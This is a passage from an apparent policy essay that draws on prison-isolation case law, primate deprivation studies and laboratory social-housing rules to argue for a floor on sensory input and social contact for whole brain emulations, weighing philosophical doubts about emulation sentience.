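A much shorter period of isolation did breach Article 3 in *Piechowicz v. Poland* (2012). Poland held a man suspected of organised crime under a "dangerous detainee" regime for two years and nine months. Staff kept him alone in a cell under constant camera surveillance, shackled his hands and feet whenever he left it, and strip-searched him at least once a day. The judges objected that the authorities kept renewing the regime almost automatically and did too little to offset his isolation.

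The length of isolation can still decide a case. The Kurdish militant leader Abdullah Öcalan was for years the only inmate of a Turkish island prison. He had no television, and bad weather often stopped his lawyers' boat. In 2005, when he had been there six years, the court found no breach of Article 3. In 2014 it found that his conditions up to November 2009, by which time he had been there more than ten years, had breached it. Neither Turkey nor Öcalan could have known in advance when the isolation would become unlawful, and nor could an operator under a similar rule.

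### Breivik's games console

Norway has isolated Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011, from almost all other prisoners since his arrest. In 2016 an Oslo court found a breach of Article 3, because his isolation had lasted so long and the prison had done too little to compensate for it. The next year an appeal court applied the same test to largely the same facts and found no breach.

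Norway's Supreme Court then refused to hear Breivik's appeal. Its decision, *Anders Behring Breivik v. State of Norway* (2017), describes three connected cells with daylight, a television, a computer, exercise equipment and a games console. Breivik could take university courses, make phone calls for 20 minutes a week and talk to a prison visitor for up to an hour and a half a week. Other visitors sat behind glass. The judges called nearly six years of isolation "extraordinarily long" but thought these measures "largely serve as a psychological substitute" for the company of other prisoners.

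They cited no research for this. Activities presumably relieve boredom, and staff and visitors provide some company, but it doesn't follow that a games console can make up for a lack of people. If a standard for emulations allowed such substitutions, operators would probably choose whichever was cheapest.

Breivik next complained to the European Court of Human Rights. A committee of three judges rejected the case as inadmissible, and its decision was final (Fredman 2018, *EIT katsoi Breivikin valituksen ilmeisen perusteettomaksi*). The committee again called the isolation "partial and relative" and deferred to the Norwegian courts' careful examination of the compensating measures (Roccatagliata 2018, *Anders Breivik did not suffer from inhuman or degrading treatments*).

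He sued again and lost in 2024, when the Oslo court held that he was still dangerous (JURIST, *Norway mass killer loses case to end solitary confinement*, 2024). In January 2025 three appeal judges also ruled against him, finding that the restrictions were justified and that his relative isolation was sufficiently offset (Arab News, *Norwegian mass murderer Breivik loses prison condition case*, 2025). By then he had spent more than 13 years apart from most other prisoners.

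### Ontario's fifteen days

Canadian law allowed prison heads to isolate prisoners for security, for someone's safety or during an investigation, with no time limit. Prisoners could leave their cells for two hours a day, plus time for a shower. The government argued that the shower brought the total above two hours, so the isolation was not solitary confinement as the Mandela Rules define it. The trial judge rejected this argument and found that perfunctory contact with staff, often through the food slot in the cell door, was not meaningful human contact.

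Canada limited the length of isolation only when it was used as a punishment, as the European committee's standards do. *Corp of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association v HMQ* (2017), a decision of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, gives the limit as 30 days for one offence and 45 days for several.

The trial judge ruled the law unconstitutional because no independent person reviewed decisions to isolate prisoners. He also accepted that long isolation harms prisoners, but he did not think it breached the ban on cruel and unusual treatment in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, partly because staff could monitor prisoners and remove anyone who deteriorated from isolation. The Court of Appeal for Ontario disagreed, reasoning that monitoring cannot prevent harm because it detects harm only after it has occurred. The law also required prison heads only to "consider" a prisoner's health,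 so they could put something else first. According to the Ontario Human Rights Commission's statement *Ontario Court of Appeal sets limits on administrative segregation* (2019), the decision was unanimous and the judges thought official discretion was an insufficient safeguard.

The trial judge had weighed isolation against its purpose, imagining a prisoner whose isolation prevents an outbreak of violence. The Court of Appeal instead compared it with life on an ordinary prison wing. By that standard, more than 15 days of isolation exposed prisoners to a risk of serious and possibly permanent harm that others did not face. The court held that isolation of this length was cruel and unusual treatment, whatever the prison's reason for it.

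This reasoning suits emulations well. Under it, the operator's purpose doesn't matter, but the drafter has to define ordinary conditions. That is harder for an emulation than for a prisoner, because no emulation has yet had an ordinary life.

The 15-day limit itself has weaker support. Juan Méndez, who had proposed it at the UN, was an expert witness. The trial judge recorded that he had moved from judging cases in context to a hard limit because governments had agreed on one in 2015. That agreement is a reason to respect the limit, but it is not evidence about what isolation does by the fifteenth day. The judges also did not set every fixed limit the campaigners asked for. They agreed in principle that prisons should not isolate mentally ill people at all, but could not determine from the evidence which illnesses to include. They refused a ban for prisoners aged 18 to 21, because nobody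 had shown that isolation stopped brain development in less than 15 days.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal was more cautious. In 2019 it struck down prolonged, indefinite segregation but did not read the order before it as requiring a 15-day cap in all circumstances, according to Borys Law's *Simon Says*. The Ontario judges gave the government 15 days to comply and later extended the deadline to 18 June 2019, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Solitary segregation or a structured intervention unit* (2019). Parliament replaced administrative segregation with new units that have no limit on how many days a prisoner can be held.

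### No automatic rule for children

The UK Supreme Court refused to set a fixed rule even for children. *AB v. Secretary of State for Justice* (2021) concerned a 15-year-old boy in Feltham, a young offender institution in London. Staff kept him alone in his cell for more than 22 hours a day for 55 days. Lower courts had found that this broke the institution's own rules. His lawyers argued that isolating anyone under 18 always breaches Article 3, or does so unless exceptional circumstances make it strictly necessary.

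The judges unanimously rejected both versions. They reasoned that the European court considers all the circumstances and has adopted no such rule, and that British courts should not go further than it has. Their argument concerns the limits of judges' powers rather than the effects of isolation on children. Parliament or the author of a standard for emulations could still adopt the rule that the court refused to create.

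The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also judges each case on its facts. In a 1992 general comment, it said that prolonged solitary confinement may amount to treatment that the Covenant bans, but it did not define "prolonged". The committee does, however, give the UN's prison rules more weight than the British judges did. *Dignity unlocked* (van Zyl Smit, 2023) explains that the committee has read the older UN rules into the Covenant, so that rules such as those on dark cells now bind the countries that signed it. A voluntary code for emulations could gain force in the same way if courts used it to interpret existing law.

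### Harm or the risk of harm

The European court requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", though judges may infer it from strong and consistent evidence. This puts prisoners who cope well at a disadvantage. In 2000 a doctor said Ramirez Sanchez was in "quite astounding" condition after six years alone. Another warned the prison in 2001 that such long isolation was "ultimately bound to cause psychological harm", and several doctors declined to certify him fit for more isolation. The judges noted that no certificate expressly said his health had suffered. He had also refused psychological help and told the court that he was in perfect health, which he put down to his strength of character.

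Breivik, by contrast, testified in tears in 2024 that his life was a nightmare, and he still lost. A psychologist assessed him as "doing well" and not depressed or suicidal, according to the South China Morning Post's *Norway mass killer Anders Behring Breivik loses human rights case*. A judge has reason to doubt a prisoner who gains from appearing ill. An emulation that complained would face the same doubt, and its operator might also say that it was only reproducing the original person's way of talking.

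American courts can rule against isolation without proof that it has already injured the prisoner. In *Helling v. McKinney* (1993), which was about tobacco smoke in a cell, the US Supreme Court held that prisoners can ask a court to end dangerous conditions before they become ill. In *Porter v. Clarke* (2019), a federal appeals court applied this principle to Virginia's death row, where men had spent years alone for 23 or 24 hours a day in cells of 71 square feet. The judges held, two to one, that the conditions created a substantial risk of serious psychological harm, and that officials had known of the risk and disregarded it. But American courts have not ruled that long isolation is cruel for every prisoner.

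The Ontario judges also relied on the risk of harm. They accepted findings that isolation has harmful effects within 48 hours and can alter brain activity within seven days. The government's expert was Robert Morgan, whose pooled analysis had found isolation no more harmful than imprisonment in general. He testified that daily health visits would probably detect prisoners whose minds were deteriorating, and the judges took his testimony as further evidence that monitoring comes too late.

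A drafter should not count these judgments as additional evidence of harm, because the judges heard experts describe much the same disputed research. In places the judges expressed more confidence than that research supports, as in the finding that indefinite isolation will cause permanent damage. The drafter can still take a rule about proof from the judgments. For emulations, proof of a substantial risk of harm should be enough, because the operator holds most of the records and nobody yet knows what psychological damage would look like in an emulation.

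### What depends on human dignity

Some of this reasoning could also protect emulated animals. European judges call treatment "inhuman" when it causes injury or intense physical or mental suffering, and an animal that can suffer could meet that test. They call treatment "degrading" when it arouses feelings of fear, anguish and inferiority capable of humiliating the victim. A monkey can be afraid, but humiliation seems to require a sense of one's own standing that few animals are likely to have. They also require prison conditions to respect "human dignity", which excludes animals by definition.

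The Inter-American Court of Human Rights relies on dignity most directly. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), a case about a student who disappeared after his arrest, the court held that prolonged isolation and loss of communication are cruel and inhuman in themselves, harm a person's psychological and moral integrity, and violate the detainee's inherent dignity as a human being. The Inter-American Commission added in 2013 that no state may legitimately use prolonged or indefinite solitary confinement. An argument from dignity needs no medical evidence, so it could protect a human emulation that seemed to be coping well, if a court accepted it as a person, but it would not protect an emulated mouse.

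The Ontario approach is easier to extend to animals. Its standard of decency depends on what the public will tolerate, and laws against cruelty show that the public finds some treatment of animals intolerable. The judges then compared the risk of harm with that of ordinary conditions, which for a mouse would mean life with other mice. The procedural protections are harder to extend, because an animal can't read the reasons for its isolation and challenge them before a judge, as a prisoner can. It needs someone with the legal right to act for it.

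Courts have disagreed about whether habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention, can be used on behalf of an animal. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, applied it to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who had lived alone in a zoo since her companions died. The judge declared her a non-human legal person and ordered the zoo to send her to a sanctuary in Brazil. In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to apply the same procedure to Happy, an elephant that the Bronx Zoo kept apart from other elephants. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and left the welfare of animals to legislation.

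## Social housing rules for laboratory primates and other animals

American, European and Swiss laws already require laboratories to provide social animals with company from the first day, and to have a reason for keeping one alone. None of them sets a general limit on how many days an animal can be kept alone, like the one for prisoners. Some of the evidence on isolated animals comes from experiments far harsher than any that human volunteers went through.

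### Monkeys raised alone

The psychologist Harry Harlow believed that infants need more from a mother than food. To test this, his group at the University of Wisconsin raised some rhesus monkeys in total isolation. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* defines this as living in a cage without seeing, hearing, smelling or touching another monkey. In partial isolation, an infant could see, hear and smell other monkeys but not touch them.

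*Total social isolation in monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965) compared three, six and twelve months of total isolation from birth. Monkeys isolated for three months came out in a state of shock, and one refused to eat and died, but the survivors soon played normally with others their age. Six months of isolation caused severe social problems, and after twelve months the monkeys hardly played.

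*Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977) lists the lasting effects of six months or more of isolation. The monkeys avoided others, mated poorly and were abnormally aggressive. They also huddled, rocked, and slapped and bit themselves. Yet they did about as well as other monkeys on all but complex learning tasks, so a test of learning alone might miss most of this damage in an emulated animal.

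Early attempts to undo the damage mostly failed. Researchers showed isolated infants photographs of other monkeys, gave them electric shocks for not approaching others, and introduced them gradually to monkeys of their own age. A caption in Harlow's *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959) describes disturbed monkeys that began to play and groom each other in a zoo but relapsed when they returned to the laboratory.

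In *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, Harlow and Suomi (1971) put monkeys that had spent their first six months in isolation with normal three-month-olds, and the isolated monkeys recovered almost completely. Isolated monkeys put with normal monkeys of their own age had regained only simple social responses. The younger "therapists" clung to the isolated monkeys without attacking, and introduced more complex play as they grew. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)* reports a similar recovery in a later study of monkeys isolated for a year. The kind of company evidently matters, and a standard that required only the presence of another animal could fail to account for this.

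It is less clear whether the treatment works years later. Strongin and colleagues tried it on an 11-year-old female who had spent her first nine months in total isolation and then lived alone in a wire cage. During 20 weeks with an infant, her social behaviour rose from under 1% to about 17% of what observers recorded, but her self-biting and other disturbed behaviour did not reliably decrease. When the researchers moved her in with six other adults raised in isolation, her social behaviour fell to zero for the first two weeks. The study involved only one monkey, and nobody can tell how much of her condition came from the early isolation and how much from the decade alone in a cage.

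### Adults moved into single cages

An emulation of an adult monkey would start with a brain that had probably developed around other monkeys, so Harlow's results apply to it only indirectly. They apply more directly to an emulation of a newborn that an operator lets grow up.

Age at isolation seems to make a large difference. According to a Columbia University lecture slide, monkeys isolated after 18 months of age did not suffer the effects of early isolation. *Pro-social 50-kHz ultrasonic communication in rats* reports that four weeks alone after weaning impaired young rats' response to the calls rats make in friendly encounters, and that a week with other rats reversed this. Isolation after adolescence did not cause the impairment.

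Adults still react when they lose their companions. *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys during routine animal husbandry* describes males that had grown up in large outdoor groups before staff moved them to single indoor cages. They showed signs resembling depression, such as a hunched posture, throughout the first two weeks. In a second group, more than half of 23 males still sometimes showed such signs between the seventh and fourteenth weeks.

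The move indoors could itself have caused this, so the better studies also move some monkeys indoors with a companion. *Recognising depression in non-human primates*, a 2025 review, describes one such study with 12 macaques in each group. The monkeys spent eight days indoors, two weeks back in their original group, and another eight days indoors. During the first stay, those housed alone slept less than those with a partner but did not hunch more. During the second, they hunched more and were less active. None of the monkeys met the review's criteria for depression. But two weeks of company did not prevent a stronger reaction the second time, which is a reason to limit repeated isolation as well as continuous isolation.

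In 2003 Corrine Lutz, Melinda Novak and a colleague published a survey of 362 singly caged monkeys at an American primate centre. Of these, 321 behaved abnormally, most often by pacing, and about a quarter bit or otherwise hurt themselves. The survey did not include monkeys housed with others for comparison. As with isolated prisoners, these monkeys may also have differed from the rest before they were isolated, because staff often house monkeys alone if they fight or are part of an invasive study.

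Studies that observe the same monkeys before and after pairing avoid much of this problem. Kate Baker and colleagues found that rhesus monkeys caged alone showed less abnormal and anxious behaviour after they got a partner. *Refinements in Clinical and Behavioral Management for Macaques on Infectious Disease Protocols*, a 2024 review, reports that paired macaques generally behave more normally, show fewer signs of stress and cope better with frightening events. DiVincenti and Wyatt reached a similar conclusion in a 2011 review of the benefits and risks of pairing. There is fairly strong evidence that adults do better with a compatible companion, but it does not show that living alone damages adults the way it damages infants.

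Wounds are a poor measure of self-injury. *Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory*, a 2026 case report, describes a monkey with more than 50 incidents of self-injury in one day. Staff killed him 11 days after the behaviour began. An examination after his death found no injuries to his arms and only small scabs and faint bruises on his legs. An emulated monkey might have no skin to wound, so an inspector would have to count its attempts to injure itself.

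### Four sets of rules

In 1985, Congress ordered better conditions for captive primates, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote a regulation to implement the order. The regulation, *Environment enhancement to promote psychological well-being* (2014), is section 3.81 of title 9 of the Code of Federal Regulations. American laboratories with federal health funding also follow the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (8th edition, 2011). The EU sets its housing standards in Annex III of *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), and the Swiss Federal Council sets Switzerland's in its animal protection ordinance, the *Tierschutzverordnung* (2008).

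| | US primate regulation | US Guide | EU Directive | Swiss ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals covered | Primates held by dealers, exhibitors and research facilities | Vertebrates in research with US Public Health Service funding | Vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, in research | Vertebrates, cephalopods and crustaceans such as lobsters, including pets and farm animals |
| Default | A written plan that provides for the social needs of group-living species | Stable pairs or groups for social species | Stable groups, except for naturally solitary species | Adequate contact with their own kind for social species; groups in laboratories |
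| Grounds for exemption | Aggression, frailty, contagious disease, other health reasons, research needs | Research needs, incompatibility, veterinary concerns | Scientific, welfare or health reasons | Medical need, disease control, incompatibility, research needs |
| Who may grant one | The attending veterinarian; for research needs, the facility's committee | The committee and the veterinarian | Member states | For research needs, the cantonal authority |
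| Review | Every 30 days for health reasons, unless the condition is permanent; at least yearly for research | Regular, but at no fixed interval | No fixed interval for single housing | Research licences expire after at most three years |

The American regulation is weaker than its place in this table may suggest, because it requires a plan but leaves most of the contents to professional standards and the veterinarian. The main goal of the Southwest National Primate Research Center's *Enhancement Plan 2025* (2025), for example, is an environment that encourages natural behaviour, including appropriate social interaction. Some facilities have argued that their plans must be adequate because their monkeys show no distress. A summary of the USDA's *Final Report on Environmental Enhancement to Promote the Psychological Well-Being* (1999) calls this short-sighted, because the law was not meant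 to let facilities wait for signs of distress before improving conditions. The Ontario judges made much the same objection to monitoring isolated prisoners.

The European annex is more specific. Laboratories may house macaques and several other primates alone "only in exceptional circumstances", and may not separate young macaques from their mothers before eight months of age. They may not house a cat alone for more than 24 hours at a time, or a dog for more than four hours. The annex also requires laboratories to give animals some control and choice over their surroundings, which is consistent with the experiments on rats and monkeys that could control their own food and lights.

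Swiss law requires each guinea pig to have at least one companion of its own species, according to *Meerschweinchenhaltung, gesetzliche Anforderungen* (2014), a leaflet from the small-animal association Kleintiere Schweiz. *Ratten im Recht* (2015) gives the same minimum for rats. These rules apply in private homes as well as laboratories.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Since February 2025, the Swiss Federal Council's *Tierschutzverordnung (TSchV) Änderung vom 20. Dezember 2024* (2024) has given every horse and donkey the right to see, hear and smell its own kind. A mule counts as company for either, but a horse and a donkey do not count as company for each other. If the canton grants an exemption, a horse and a donkey that had already lived together for many years may stay together until one dies or is sold. Regulators evidently thought that separating an established pair could be worse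 than leaving each animal with the wrong species. A rule for emulations would also need to define suitable company.

The European changes began to apply on 4 December 2026. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* (2024) tells laboratories to avoid "prolonged single housing" of zebrafish, but doesn't define "prolonged". It also adds cephalopod standards, which must take account of whether a species lives in groups or alone. The European Commission says the 2010 directive had no specific standards for these animals because there was too little evidence at the time. Eurogroup for Animals' *More comprehensive update of annexes of animals in science Directive needed* (2024) argued for a wider revision.

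The American regulation has changed less. Its opening requirements had the same wording in May 2025 as in the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

### Fighting, bars and solitary species

Animals housed together can injure each other, so the rules allow laboratories to house some apart. Under the American regulation, a plan may provide for housing a vicious or overly aggressive primate separately. The Swiss ordinance allows laboratories to separate incompatible animals in exceptional cases and for a limited time. The European rule on cats goes further by allowing a laboratory to house a repeatedly aggressive cat alone only if it cannot find a compatible companion. This is the best of the three approaches, since an animal that fights one partner may get on with another.

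Some laboratories put a barrier between two animals so that they can touch each other but stay in separate cages. *Recommendations for Abnormal Behaviour Ethograms in Monkey Research* describes how 1,327 rhesus monkeys were housed indoors at a Californian centre, where 106 of them had lived with a mesh grate between them and a neighbour. In 2012 Baker and colleagues compared this kind of contact with full contact in 19 pairs of female macaques. Rhesus monkeys showed more abnormal and tense behaviour with the barrier in place, but long-tailed macaques showed no clear difference. The study did not include monkeys living alone, so it does not show whether contact through a barrier is better than none.

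Sight and sound alone are a weaker substitute. The American regulation requires that a singly housed primate be able to see and hear others, unless the veterinarian thinks this would endanger the animal. Harlow called a similar condition partial isolation. Strongin and colleagues mention a 15-year-old male raised in partial isolation who still bit and slapped himself after seven months with an infant, though his early rearing may have been the cause. Mirrors count as enrichment under the regulation, but not as company.

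Swiss regulators accept even less social contact for rabbits. According to *Sozialkontakte bei Kaninchen* (2016), guidance from the federal veterinary office (BLV), "adequate" contact means at least being able to smell and hear other rabbits. Young rabbits must have company for their first eight weeks, but owners may then keep them in separate pens. *Tiere brauchen Sozialkontakte* (2024), a VegInfo article on Swiss animal law, criticizes the ordinance for severely restricting animals' access to social contact. A rule that calls for "adequate" contact can sound generous while requiring very little. The guinea pig rule avoids this problem by specifying a number of companions.

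Compulsory company could harm solitary animals. Under the new European standards, laboratories must limit how much young octopuses and squid see of one another. An emulation of a solitary animal would need a similar exception, based on how its species lives rather than on the operator's convenience.

### Exemptions for research

The research exemption is the hardest to control, because the person who asks for it benefits from it. Some requests have a scientific basis. In studies of SIV, the monkey equivalent of HIV, a bite could pass the virus from one monkey to another and spoil the results. *Neurocognitive dysfunction and pharmacological intervention using guanfacine in a rhesus macaque model* describes a test of a drug for self-injury in which researchers housed 19 males alone, partly to be sure that each monkey had caused its own wounds. But isolation may worsen the self-injury that such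 a drug is meant to treat.

Exemptions are also common, so a large share of the animals covered by a rule can live alone even when social housing is the stated norm. *Temperament Predicts the Quality of Social Interactions in Captive Female Rhesus Macaques* cites a 2014 survey in which about 83% of rhesus macaques in American research lived with others, but only about half of research primates kept indoors did. At the Californian centre, 685 of the 1,327 indoor monkeys lived alone during at least some of the observations.

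Swiss law makes this exemption somewhat harder to obtain. An experiment that isolates animals repeatedly or for long periods counts as burdening them, so a cantonal committee must examine it and the authority must weigh the burden against the expected benefit. The researcher has to justify each departure from the housing rules and keep it as short as possible. The 2024 amendment also bars animal welfare officers from directing experiments they oversee, although some existing officers have until 2027 to comply. An operator's own staff would face the same conflict of interest when deciding whether an emulation should have company.

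### Company by default or a limit in days

Any limit on isolation set in days is partly arbitrary. A rule that requires companions by default avoids this problem. It applies from the first hour, and the laboratory has to find a companion or justify not having one, even if the animal seems well.

The weakness of the American rules is that an exemption from social housing can last for years. The committee must review a research exemption at least once a year, but it can renew the exemption any number of times. If a veterinarian exempts a monkey because of a permanent condition, the 30-day reviews do not apply. By contrast, a prison that follows the Mandela Rules must end solitary confinement after 15 days, whatever its reasons.

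A sufficiently valuable experiment can justify going below these animal rules, so they are not strict minimums. The European limits for cats and dogs show that a rule can require company by default and also limit time alone, though they too allow exemptions. A stricter version for emulations could allow only exemptions that benefit the emulated animal, and give each one an end date. A laboratory could then separate an emulated monkey from a partner that attacks it while staff look for a better partner, but could not isolate it for a year just because the results would be useful.

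## Deciding whether this evidence can bind those who run emulations

All the people and animals in these studies had living bodies, and nobody has yet isolated an emulation. To apply the evidence to emulations, a drafter needs an argument with five premises:

1. The harm of deprivation and isolation arises from processes in the brain.
2. A faithful emulation reproduces those processes.
3. An emulation without input or company is in a situation relevantly like that of a deprived or isolated person or animal.
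4. The resulting state matters morally.
5. A binding floor is the right response.

None of these is certain. If a drafter gave each of the first four an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%. A rule that required near certainty would therefore probably never take effect, so the drafter also has to decide how much certainty to require.

### Harm from the brain and harm from the body

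The first premise fits some of the evidence much better than the rest. At Manitoba, a week of goggles and noise slowed people's brain waves and impaired their reasoning, and it is hard to see how such effects could arise outside the brain. The premise fits the North Carolina death records less well, because a released prisoner who dies of an overdose or is murdered has returned to a place with drugs and enemies, and an emulation has no such place to return to. A drafter should rely mainly on the findings about distress and thinking, and hardly at all on deaths of this kind.

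Even distress depends partly on the body. When people are frightened, their adrenal glands release stress hormones that act on the brain. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022), a sceptical paper about whole brain emulation, points out that a map of the brain's wiring leaves out these hormones. An emulation would have them only if its builders also modelled the glands. Without the hormones, its fear might be milder, but it might also last longer, because stress hormones normally help to switch off the response that produced them.

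### What a copy inherits

Mandelbaum argues mainly against the second premise, at least for models built from wiring alone. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit without altering any connections. Such chemicals can affect every neuron and synapse in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Many drugs that calm or excite people probably don't change their wiring either. So a model could copy every connection in someone's brain and still lack that person's boredom or panic.

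This is a good reason to doubt that the fly models of 2026 feel anything, but a weaker objection to emulation in general, because a faithful emulation has to include all the causes that matter, including chemical ones. Mandelbaum replies that such a detailed model may be out of reach for a very long time. If so, setting a minimum can wait, but the case for having one when such models arrive is unchanged.

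His other objection would apply even to a perfect model. On one of the main theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious because the mind has a thought about it. On another, it is conscious because many other processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. Software could meet both conditions. On a third theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, consciousness depends on the biology of brains, so an emulation might behave exactly like a frightened person and feel nothing. Mandelbaum calls this theory very much alive but extremely underspecified. He doubts one of Block's arguments for it and does not claim that it is true. His paper is a reason to lower the probability that an emulation is conscious, but not to set it at zero.

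It will be hard to find out who is right. Sandberg told Live Science that we may have to wait until we can ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious or is in pain. But a faithful copy of a person would presumably say yes whichever of these theories is true, because its speech would have the same internal causes as the person's. Mandelbaum suggests that motivation may require feeling, in which case an emulation without feelings would not bother to answer. An answer would then be better evidence of feeling, but only for people who already accept his view of motivation.

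Early emulations will probably have faults, and faults do not reliably make a mind suffer less. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compares the first conscious machines to infants with severe cognitive and emotional deficits and says they would also experience those deficits. An emulation might inherit a working fear response but lose the ability to calm down. Anyone drafting rules for emulations should not assume that a model with half the fidelity has half the capacity to suffer.

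### An emptier condition than any cell

The third premise compares an emulation's situation with a prisoner's or a volunteer's. The comparison overstates the harm in some ways, because an emulation has no muscles to waste, has no guards to fear, and will not leave isolation with a criminal record.

In other ways the comparison understates the harm, because no deprivation experiment has removed balance, touch and signals from inside the body together. The McGill students could feel the bed, and people in flotation tanks notice their heartbeat more than usual. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) reports no known patient who has lost every sensory pathway while the nerves for movement still worked. An emulation could be in that position if its builders connected its outputs before its inputs.

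The nearest human cases are medical. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which inflammation damages the nerves outside the brain, some patients become completely paralysed and lose much of their sensation. According to Bayne and colleagues, many report vivid dreams and intense hallucinations, some like those people have in sensory deprivation tanks. A few patients become so unresponsive that they seem brain-dead, yet their brain recordings resemble those of awake people or are only slightly slowed. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious while paralysed. At certain doses, the anaesthetic ketamine blocks signals from the outside world and the body, and patients under it can have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences.

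Both cases are confounded, because Guillain–Barré patients are gravely ill and in intensive care, and ketamine changes the brain's chemistry as well as its input. But together they count against the idea that a brain without input switches off.

Some philosophers hold that a brain is conscious only while it interacts with a body and surroundings. Bayne and colleagues do not assume this, but they allow that a disconnected brain might stay conscious only briefly without outside input. If that is right, a long period of low input would gradually become more like a pause, and the worst of it would come early. This is a reason to apply the minimum from the first hours, not only after a fortnight.

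### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of consciousness that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed through movement. They consider three places where one might exist, including a brain kept alive outside the head and a cerebral organoid, a small structure grown from stem cells that resembles parts of a developing brain. In 2019 researchers restored circulation and some cell activity in pig brains up to four hours after death. They saw no organised activity across the whole brain, but the fluid they used contained a drug that suppresses such activity.

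The third case has produced the most evidence. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections of all or much of one half of the brain. They leave the disconnected tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, recorded brain activity from the scalps of ten awake children before surgery and again about seven months to three years after it. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced slow waves. Its score on the main measure, which compares slow activity with fast, fell between those of two stages of deep sleep in a comparison group of 44 children. The connected side still looked awake. Colombo and colleagues provisionally infer that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness.

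Brain scans leave more room for doubt. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) also inferred a reduced level of consciousness, but not its absence. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 patients and could analyse the isolated half in eight. In those eight they found the default-mode network, a set of regions that become active together when people daydream or remember. They consider this network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Colombo and colleagues note that such networks can persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and that people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams. The slow waves are better evidence, but they were recorded in ten children.

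An emulation without input would not necessarily sleep. The connected half of each child's brain had also lost its links to the other half, yet its activity did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues therefore attribute the slow waves mainly to the loss of signals from deeper structures, such as the thalamus and brainstem, that keep the cortex awake. A whole brain emulation would still have those structures, so with its senses cut off it would be more like the Guillain–Barré patients. An emulation of the cortex alone would be more like the isolated hemisphere, and might be unlikely to suffer unless its builders replaced the missing signals.

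An inspector could test which of these states a model was in. Bayne and colleagues suggest stimulating a brain with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex its response is, a method that has detected consciousness in dreaming and anaesthetised people. Doing the same in software should be easy. But *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, by Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, questions whether complexity shows awareness in tissue that cannot report anything. And a faithful emulation of a waking brain would pass the test even if Block's biological theory were true and the emulation felt nothing. The test could therefore distinguish waking models from sleeping ones, but it couldn't show whether a model felt anything.

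### What Sandberg's rule can support

The fourth premise is that the emulation's state matters morally. Sandberg's rule is that people should treat an emulated animal as they would the original. He calls this a "better safe than sorry" strategy in Live Science, so it does not prove the premise.

The rule rests on comparing two mistakes. Furnishing a virtual cage for a mouse that feels nothing wastes a little money, while leaving a feeling mouse in an empty void does it real harm. This comparison supports cheap protections better than expensive ones, because the rule requires as much for a model with a 1% chance of being sentient as for one with a 90% chance. In a passage quoted by MercatorNet, Sandberg himself foresees many damaged emulation "patients" whom nobody is allowed to switch off. Caution alone probably cannot justify caring for all of them forever.

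Requiring a minimum of sensory input and social contact is much closer to requiring a virtual cage than to requiring perpetual care. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg also suggested in a talk that existing virtual worlds might be too boring for emulations and need improving. Improving them would raise the cost, though probably not by much compared with the cost of the emulation itself.

### How much proof to ask for

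The obvious way to prove that isolation harms emulations would be to isolate some and see what happens, and the stronger the evidence of harm, the more harm researchers would have done to get it. If regulators wait for that proof before setting rules, operators also have little reason to pay for the study, since they can keep isolating emulations without it.

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Birch (2025) proposes that when experts disagree about whether a system is sentient, we should ask instead whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither. A candidate is a system that has a realistic possibility of being sentient and for which there is enough evidence to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this, but further research might change its status. Birch argues that people who deal with candidates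 should take proportionate precautions, enough to address the risk without imposing needless burdens.

A detailed emulation of a human or a mouse would be a strong candidate, since two of the three theories Mandelbaum discusses allow it to be conscious. A fly model built from wiring alone is at most an investigation priority. This threshold keeps the floor from applying to every program with a tiny chance of feeling something, which would be hard to prevent by appealing to caution alone.

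In a commentary on Birch, Zuradzki asks for a better justification, one that varies with the subject, for giving priority to the danger of overlooking sentience. He also distinguishes several kinds of risk aversion that lead to different policies. A regulator who most fears causing suffering will want a strict floor, while one who most fears spending money on protections that help nobody will want a weak one. Birch's method doesn't resolve this disagreement, which matters less when compliance costs little.

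Setting a floor on sensory input and social contact requires both proof that a model is a candidate for sentience and evidence that isolation would harm it if it were sentient. For the second requirement, a substantial risk of serious harm to some members of the original species should be enough. The prison studies meet that standard because researchers disagree about the average harm but agree that some prisoners suffer severely.

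Copying makes this minority more important. A thousand isolated prisoners vary, and some cope well, whereas a thousand copies of one person are likely to respond alike. If that person is one of those who break down in isolation, the operator may have a thousand severe cases, which the population average would not have predicted.

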